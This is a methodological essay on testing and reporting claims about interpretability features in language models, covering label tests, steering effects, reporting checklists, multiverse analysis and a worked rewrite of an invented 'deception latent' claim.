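| Text | If it detects doses | If it detects "mg" | If it detects only doses with "mg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 200 mg twice a day" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "Two tablets at bedtime" | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| "Sodium 140 mg" | Silent | Fires | Silent |

The last column is easy to forget. A researcher who tests the latent only on food labels would find that it doesn't activate and might accept the label "medicine doses", although it doesn't activate on any dose written without "mg".

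Minimal pairs are harder to write for abstract concepts such as reasoning. Removing the reasoning from a passage also changes its words, so a single pair can't isolate the reasoning. A researcher can reduce this problem by removing the reasoning in several ways and checking whether the feature's activation falls each time.

### Testing 300 neuron explanations

Huang and colleagues applied a test of this kind to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose explanations scored highest. For each neuron, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the explanation covered those strings.

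On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their explanations covered (recall), and the explanations covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired (precision). Huang and colleagues use these two terms the other way round. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

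All 300 explanations had autointerpretability scores of at least 0.8. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages reveal the error about 0.5% of the time.

Some of the low precision probably comes from the threshold, since Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while the explanations were mainly meant to describe strong activations. Counting only strong activations might have raised precision, but it could not have raised the recall of 0.64.

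### Texts like the feature's own examples

A researcher can also test a feature without a written description of it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* gives a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asks for ten new, similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding a description of the latent made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

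Most latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents had high sensitivity. But sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with autointerpretability scores, and 23 of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 fired on at most two of their ten new texts. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One likely cause is feature absorption, since a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can fire in place of general ones.

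Low sensitivity could mean that the new texts were poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared single texts with a latent's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They judged that 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. This is good evidence that the failures were real, although at least one annotator was also an author of the study.

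With ten texts, a sensitivity of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.76, so a researcher who cares about one latent should generate more texts. A latent can also have high sensitivity because it responds to a cue rather than to C. If all 15 examples of latent 4217 contain "mg", the new texts will probably contain it too, and a latent that responds only to "mg" would pass. The test can show that a latent fails to activate on texts much like its own examples, but finding out whether it responds to C or to a cue requires texts that contain one without the other.

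### The same sentence in another script

Translation is a demanding form of paraphrase because it changes nearly all the words but keeps the meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a study by Sripad Karne, uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

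Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and ran them through Gemma-3-27B. The study selected latents that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". It then measured how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

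| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Karne acknowledges that this comparison overstates the gap, because latents were selected only if they fired on both the English and Russian versions of the same sentences. Comparing Cyrillic and Latin versions of otherwise identical sentences avoids this bias. At layer 53, the miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin script (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), but at layer 16 there was no clear difference.

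Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms of language that the model saw most often in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four. The study did not test this explanation directly. It also read activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent that counted as a miss may have fired earlier in the sentence.

Most of these latents did fire on the Serbian sentences, so their labels were not entirely wrong. But a researcher could not tell from the label "Olympic athletes" that a latent may miss a third of such sentences in one script, and testing only English text would not reveal it.

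### Detecting a concept and using it

A latent that passes all these tests still may not affect what the model does. Later layers may not use its direction, or they may get the same information from other latents. Conversely, a latent can strongly affect the next word even though the texts that activate it have no simple description.

Huang and colleagues swapped a neuron's activations between texts to test whether the model uses the neuron as its label says. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation in this text with its activation in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

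They ran similar tasks on numbers, verbs, times and places. Except in the tasks on numbers, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring explanations for a concept had little more effect than swapping the same number of random neurons. Swapping neurons whose activations correlated with the concept in the test texts had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the total effect. So the concepts did influence the output through MLP neurons, but the explanations were poor at identifying which ones.

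Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. A failed test doesn't prove that a neuron has no role, because the neuron might matter in a task that nobody tried. But each failure makes such a role less plausible, especially when the task clearly depends on the concept in the neuron's label.

### Input features and output features

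Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure detection and effect separately. They start from the 20 words or word pieces that a latent's decoder direction would most promote if it fed straight into the model's output (a technique called the logit lens). The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and see how much this raises the best-ranked token on the list:

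output score = P(latent amplified) − P(latent unchanged)

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few latents had both. One latent in layer 8 fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing "primary school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

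Even a latent with high scores on both can have an effect that you wouldn't predict from its label. One in layer 18 fired on "contact", but amplifying it made the model write "lenses". Someone who relied on the label to get text about contacting people would have chosen the wrong latent. It makes sense to give such latents two labels, one for what activates them and one for what they promote.

Both scores depend on the same list of 20 tokens. When both are low, as in the middle layers, the latent may be unimportant, or the list may describe it poorly.

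Arad and colleagues then steered with only the latents that had high output scores. On their own measure, average success roughly doubled, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of this gain is built in, because the measure counts how often the generated text contains tokens from the same list. They also ran a more independent test on the AxBench benchmark, where a language model rates whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

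| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | Published AxBench score for latents | Arad and colleagues, no filter | Arad and colleagues, output score ≥ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing the filtered latents with the published scores. The filtered latents scored 1.9 times as high as the unfiltered latents in the same experiment at layer 20, and 1.2 times as high at layer 31, so the filter seems to help, but by less than the paper reports. The rest of the difference must come from something else in the set-up, such as different instructions or unstable ratings. Simply prompting the model for the concept scored above 1.07 at both layers.

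*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing latents only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. Researchers choosing a latent for steering should therefore rank candidates by their measured effects.

### What an intervention establishes

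Different interventions support different claims:

| Intervention | What a change in the output supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the feature | The output depended on the feature in these texts | Whether the label describes what the feature contributed |
| Amplifying it | Adding this direction at this strength can cause the change | Whether the feature does this at its normal strength |
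| Swapping in its activation from another text | The feature carries information that decides between these outputs | Whether the model uses it in other tasks |

Each of these tests needs a comparison with a random direction of the same length, and with texts where C is irrelevant. A researcher who amplifies a feature should try several strengths, because a very large change can damage any output. The effect of removing a feature can depend on the token where it is removed, and other parts of the network can compensate for the loss.

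Interventions don't replace the tests of the label, because removing a latent that responds only to "mg" would also worsen predictions about doses. To distinguish this latent from one that responds to doses, the researcher has to remove the latent on the same three types of text as before: doses with "mg", doses without it, and food labels.

### How far a finite set of tests can go

No finite set of tests can prove what a feature means, because it may behave differently on the next text. The same limit applies to every empirical claim. The practical aim is a claim that has a stated scope and has held up under specific attempts to refute it.

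Deliberate counterexamples can disprove the claim that a latent fires only on doses, but estimating how often it fires on other text requires random samples. If latent 4217 doesn't fire on any of 60 randomly chosen food labels that contain "mg", the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on how often it fires on such labels. If a language model told to trigger the latent succeeds with three passages about food, the claim is false, but those passages can't be used to estimate how often the latent fires on ordinary text that doesn't mention doses.

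Ma and colleagues' definition requires a feature to be stable under every meaning-preserving paraphrase, which is probably too strict for most purposes. A feature can still mean what its label says if it sometimes activates on inputs the label doesn't describe. People need to know how often that happens, and whether the feature ever fails to activate on inputs the label does describe.

A defensible claim about latent 4217 might be, "In English patient leaflets, it fires on 70% of doses written with 'mg', 45% of other doses and 3% of amounts that aren't doses. Removing it makes the model worse at predicting doses but not at predicting football reports." This claim covers only English leaflets, so it would not be contradicted if the latent missed most doses in Russian. It would be contradicted if the latent fired on 30% of the ingredient lists in a new sample of English leaflets.

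## Writing the report

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists missing baselines and poor reproducibility among the problems of mechanistic interpretability and calls for established reporting practices. The table below covers one claim about one feature or set of features. Most of it can go in an appendix.

### A table to copy

| Field | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and population | The exact claim, and the texts or images it covers | Without a population, nobody can tell whether the corpus suits the claim |
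| Corpus | Name, version, number of documents and tokens, sampling method, source of the negative examples | Rare concepts lower precision, and easy negatives raise AUC |
| Thresholds | Every cut-off, with the rule and the data that set it | A cut-off chosen on the test data inflates the score |
| Sample sizes | Examples per feature, number of features, repeat runs, features lost to filters | Each one limits a different error |
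| Model and location | Model version, layer and total number of layers, component, treatment of special tokens | Activations grow with depth, and one start marker can dominate an average |
| Dictionary | Name, type, width, sparsity, training corpus, seed | A dictionary with another seed may lack the latent |
| Scoring | Model versions, full prompts, formula for the score | Scores with the same name can have different formulas |
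| Search | Features, layers, thresholds and metrics tried | The best of many scores is usually too high |
| Baselines | Results for shuffled labels, an untrained network and the simplest rival method | A useless feature can also score well |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and the unit resampled to get it | Tokens from one document are not independent |
| Tests of meaning | Near misses, paraphrases and new domains, with every failure | Failures mark where the label stops applying |
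| Causal effect | Tokens where the feature was removed, raw and normalised effect, result for a random direction | The effect depends on the token and on the size of the change |

If a researcher did not run a test, its entry should be "not tested". Deleting the row would keep readers from knowing whether the test was not run or went badly.

Work in neighbouring fields supports two of the rows. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which studies methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, warns that unstable single estimates can give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) studies AI systems that analyse data and argues that researchers should disclose the exact prompts, just as they disclose code and data. The same argument applies to the prompts used to produce an autointerpretability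 score.

Publishing the index number and score of every latent in the sample also helps readers find mistakes. Noël describes a fault in which the analysis software compared results on a small corpus with results on a larger one, although the two samples had only 7 of 240 latents in common. A difference between latents therefore looked like an effect of corpus size. Anyone with both lists of index numbers could have found the mistake.

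### Two published proposals

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for autointerpretability scores with five fields:

- the corpus, with its name, size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researcher selected them
- the number of independent draws, with an admission if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked features

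Each of the checklist's five fields corresponds to something that changed scores in the paper's experiments. But the checklist leaves out the layer and the scorer, the model that produces the scores, although the paper acknowledges that both can influence scores. It also omits the dictionary, the non-activating passages, the number of features and a baseline.

Noël's protocol is for measurements of a latent's causal effect. It has four main items:

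- Report the token position where the removal took place, and how many positions per latent.
- Divide the effect by the length of the vector that the removal took away.
- Leave out special tokens before averaging anything, and check that the explained variance has a sensible value.
- Report the range of results across defensible ways of training the dictionary.

Four more items cover near-duplicate latents, latents that act directly on the output, the sampling scheme, and a second kind of effect measure. None of the main items covers the evaluation corpus, though Noël found that using more text reduced agreement across dictionaries on where to measure a latent. The protocol also has no item for how many latents the researcher searched.

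The two proposals fit together fairly well because one covers explanations and the other covers effects, but neither requires a test of whether the label is right. A researcher could follow both and still publish a stable, carefully normalised measurement of an "mg" latent under the label "medicine doses".

Noël also checked five published papers against the protocol, including the dictionary papers by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues. All five set single latents to zero and report the size of the effect. According to the text of the audit, none of them states the position, but the audit's table lists "one curated token" for Templeton and colleagues. None of the papers reports dividing by the length of the removed vector, though one normalises in a different way.

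The audit covers only what the papers state, so the researchers may have controlled for these things without writing it down. Noël's own earlier draft left out the position too. The audit has too few papers to estimate how common the omission is, since it covers only five, chosen because they use one method. But the five are well known, and readers cannot recover the position from them.

### When a choice reverses the result

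Noël reports that two of these choices can reverse the result of a comparison, but demonstrates this only for normalisation. In that comparison, Noël tested whether the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's latents have larger effects than equally rare latents in an untrained random dictionary.

| Measure of effect | Typical ratio, trained to random | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw KL divergence | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.96 |
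| KL divergence per unit of vector length | 1.69 | 1.17 to 2.50 |

Both rows use the same 40 trained and 35 random latents. The trained latents matter less than the random ones by the first measure and more by the second. The results differ because removing a rare latent usually changes the activations less. The median length of the removed vector was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most common tenth.

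I wouldn't call either row wrong, because they measure different things. The raw effect measures how much the output depends on the latent at its usual strength. The normalised effect roughly measures how sensitive the output is to the latent's direction, but it still varies with the vector's length. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of that length, so doubling the length quadruples the raw effect and doubles the normalised one. Reporting both effects and the vector length lets readers choose which measure to use.

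The other choice is whether to include special tokens. As described earlier, including the first position can make a dictionary's explained variance negative. Noël does not show that this reverses the ranking of two dictionaries, but a reversal seems quite possible when one researcher includes that position and another does not.

### Reporting several settings

Often no single setting is clearly right. Short et al. (2026), in a guide for several disciplines, note that such choices are often defensible but rarely have strong theoretical support. In that case, a researcher can run all the defensible settings and report all the results. This is called a multiverse analysis, a term from *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016).

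The procedure is to list every arbitrary choice and the reasonable options for each, drop combinations that contradict each other, and run the analysis with each remaining combination. Steegen and colleagues applied it to a published finding that fertility and relationship status together affect women's religiosity. The original analysis of one study gave a p-value of 0.012, but only seven of 120 reasonable ways to prepare the same data gave a p-value below 0.05. Fixing the analysis in advance would not have revealed this variation, because the researcher would have committed to only one of the 120.

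For features, a small grid is usually enough. In an invented example, a researcher suspects that latent 4021 detects deception and writes 400 test dialogues. Half contain a lie and half an honest reply, and within each half, 50% mention a secret. Three choices seem arbitrary: whether to summarise a text by its highest or its average activation, whether to read the whole dialogue or only the reply, and whether people or a language model should write the dialogues. The researcher therefore has a model write another 400 to the same plan. These are the AUCs for separating lies from honest replies:

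| Activation | Tokens read | Written by people | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Reply | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Highest | Whole dialogue | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Average | Reply | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Average | Whole dialogue | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The researcher could summarize the results as "The AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 across eight settings and was at least 0.70 in three." The researcher should add which choice affected the AUC most. Reading the whole dialogue lowered it by 0.08 to 0.14, while changing the author of the dialogues shifted it by 0.05.

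*IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display such analyses, distinguishes interest in the estimates from interest in the specifications (the combinations of choices that produced them), and argues that current reporting styles serve the latter badly. With eight settings, a report can easily fix this by including the full table, which fits on the page.

The share of settings is not a probability. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn that readers easily mistake the most frequent result for the most likely one, although the settings may not be equally good and are not independent. The share also depends on who chooses the settings. A researcher who thought it wrong to read the whole dialogue, because the latent might be reacting to the question, would drop four settings and report "at least 0.70 in three of four". Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups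 that ran this kind of analysis on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being is small, and the other found a substantial negative link between social media and well-being for girls. It makes sense to fix the list of settings before seeing any results and to give a reason for each option.

All the settings in a grid should also measure the same thing. If half of them counted misleading silence as a lie and half did not, the spread would mix uncertainty about the measurement with uncertainty about what counts as a lie. It is better to use two grids, one for each definition.

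Noël tested whether latents have larger normalised effects when the dictionary's decoder can move freely than when it must stay near its random starting directions. Across eight comparisons the ratio ran from 1.01 to 2.30, and six of the intervals excluded 1. But only two of the comparisons changed the decoder's freedom alone, and their ratios were 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) and 1.36 (1.24 to 1.58). The largest ratios involved a dictionary with half as many active latents. Each latent in that dictionary contributes more to the reconstruction, so removing one has a larger effect. Noël treats the two matched comparisons as the result and the other six as a sensitivity check, which seems right.

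### Comparing numbers from two papers

Two numbers are comparable if their settings differ only in the thing being compared and the gap between them is larger than the smallest reliable difference for that metric. A comparison of dictionaries, for example, should use the same corpus, layer, scorer and thresholds.

Two papers can use the same name for different metrics. The detection score in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* is accuracy, while van der Ben and colleagues use AUC. The scorer described earlier, which always answers yes, would look good with an accuracy of 0.86, but its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

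| What differs | What to do |
|---|---|
| Formula for the score | Recompute both scores from the individual answers |
| Firing threshold | Recompute both from stored activations at one threshold |
| Prevalence of the concept | Convert precision using the hit rate and false-alarm rate |
| Corpus or negative examples | Run both features on one common corpus |
| Scoring model or prompt | Rescore a random sample of both sets of features with one scorer and one prompt |
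| Layer | Rerun at the same relative depth, or report both curves over layers |
| Tokens used for a causal effect | Remove both latents at a shared set of tokens |
| Amount of searching | Score both features on texts that neither researcher used to select them |

The first three rows need no new model runs if the researchers published their activations and answers, which is a good reason to publish them.

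It is worth reproducing another paper's number in its original setting before changing the setting. Noël followed the exact specification of a published method for detecting latents that respond to a single token, but found only 41% to 44% of the reported share. The cause is unknown. If Noël had started with a new layer or corpus, the shortfall would have looked like an effect of that change.

A high correlation between scorers can also mislead. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train dictionaries, scored its explanations with GPT-5-mini and again with GPT-5. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. This supports ranking latents with either model, but not comparing an average from one model with an average from the other. If GPT-5 had scored every latent exactly 0.05 higher than GPT-5-mini did, the correlation would have been 1, but the averages would still have differed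 by 0.05.

When a rerun is impossible, a paper can still print both numbers side by side with their settings, but it shouldn't rank them.

### Rewriting one claim

Here is a sentence of a familiar kind, with the invented latent from the grid:

> Latent 4021 is a deception feature, AUC 0.94.

The number has no setting, and the label claims more than any AUC can support. All the data that follow are invented too. The first repair is to state what the researcher measured:

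> On 200 English role-play dialogues, half of them containing a lie, latent 4021 (layer 16, dictionary D) separated lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.94.

This is true, but the researcher used the same 200 dialogues to find the latent, after searching three layers with 16,384 latents each. With shuffled labels, the best AUC in the whole search stayed below 0.68 in 95% of repeats, so luck alone does not explain 0.94. It can still have inflated the figure, so the next version reports the search and a score on fresh dialogues:

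> Latent 4021 had the highest AUC among 49,152 latents from three layers. On 200 held-out dialogues, its AUC was 0.89 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.94).

The report next gives a baseline rule that flags any reply mentioning a secret. In the held-out dialogues, 90 of the 100 lies mention a secret, but only 6 of the 100 honest replies do, so the rule has an AUC of (0.90 + 0.94)/2, or 0.92. The latent does about as well, so the evidence so far doesn't favour "deception" over "secrets" as a label for it.

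The 400 dialogues from the grid separate the two explanations, because the rule scores 0.50 on them. These are the shares of replies on which the latent fires, with 100 human-written dialogues in each cell:

| | Mentions a secret | Doesn't mention a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 90% | 36% |
| Honest reply | 54% | 4% |

Mentioning a secret raises the firing rate by 50 to 54 percentage points, and lying raises it by 32 to 36. The latent responds to both, and more to secrets. The original label would have led someone to expect silence on honest replies about surprise parties, yet it fires on more than half of the honest replies that mention a secret. The researcher can now write a version for the main text:

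> Latent 4021 (layer 16 residual stream, dictionary D) had the highest AUC for lies among 49,152 latents from three layers. On 200 held-out English role-play dialogues, its AUC was 0.89 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.94), but a rule that detects talk of secrets scored 0.92. On 400 dialogues that balance lies and secrets, its AUC was 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74) and ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 across eight settings. The latent responds to lying, but more strongly to talk of secrets. We did not test whether the model uses it.

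An abstract may have room for only one sentence. That sentence should keep the population, the number from the hardest fair test and the most important failure. The dictionary, the layer and the search can wait for the methods section:

> In English role-play dialogues, a latent selected for detecting lies separated lies from honest replies only modestly after we controlled for talk of secrets (AUC 0.69, 95% interval 0.64 to 0.74).

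Someone who builds a lie detector based on the original sentence would get false alarms on half of all honest conversations about secrets. The revised sentence is less exciting than "deception feature", and some researchers will worry that nobody will read a paper that uses it.

### Objections

Long checklists take time, and people learn to fill them in without thinking. For example, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "NA" to a conference checklist question about training and test details, because the researchers trained no model. The answer is understandable, since the question is mostly about training. But an interpretability study can depend on dozens of measurement choices without any training, and a general checklist will not prompt researchers to report them.

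The table in this section has values to fill in instead of boxes to tick, so empty answers are easier to spot. Most of the values are already in the experiment's configuration files, so a script can print them. They also take little space. *C²R* uses one paragraph to report 128 latents per dictionary, 2 million tokens, 15 passages for the explainer, 15 new ones for the judge, and the judge's name, with the prompts in an appendix. That paragraph would be nearly complete if it also gave the share of the 15 test passages that activate the latent and an interval for the average.

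The share also affects how to interpret another of the paper's figures. GPT-5-mini's answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, and "yes" was equally common for people and the model, then one answer made up only about 5% or 6% of the total. A judge that always gave the more common answer would have matched people about 94% of the time.

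The rows for repeat runs, baselines and tests of meaning take a lot of work to fill in. AI systems can now do much of that work, and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* suggests that they could make multiverse reporting routine. They also make it easy to search for a flattering setting. In the same study, searching for specifications shifted the conclusions far more than the analysts' prior beliefs did, so a researcher who uses such systems should report every run.

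Requiring every paper to use the same settings would make results easier to compare, and Ghosh and colleagues already call SAEBench the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. But a standard can keep a bad metric in use, because each new paper needs the old numbers for comparison. On Chanin's artificial data, one SAEBench score tended to rank better dictionaries lower at its largest setting. If every paper had used that setting, the scores would have been comparable but misleading about which dictionaries were better.

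A paper should report two results, one in the standard setting for comparison and one in the setting that suits the claim. If they disagree, the paper should base its conclusion on the second and say so. Benchmark maintainers can help by numbering each version and withdrawing metrics that fail on data with known features.

Exploratory work is harder to report this way because someone browsing a new dictionary does not yet know which corpus or threshold will matter. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, a statistics paper, acknowledges that fixing an analysis in advance is more difficult for exploratory questions. People would publish fewer odd observations if they had to include the full table at that stage, and some of those observations lead to good experiments.

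But exploring freely doesn't conflict with describing what one did. For an exploratory finding, five facts are enough:

- the model, layer, dictionary and latent number
- the text that the researcher read
- how many features the researcher looked at before choosing this one
- what the label is based on
- which tests of the label are still missing

They fit in a few lines:

> In an exploratory analysis, we read the 20 top-activating web passages for each of 60 random latents in dictionary D (layer 16). For latent 4021, 17 of the 20 were about secrets or lies. We have not tested the label on weaker activations, on near misses or on other text.
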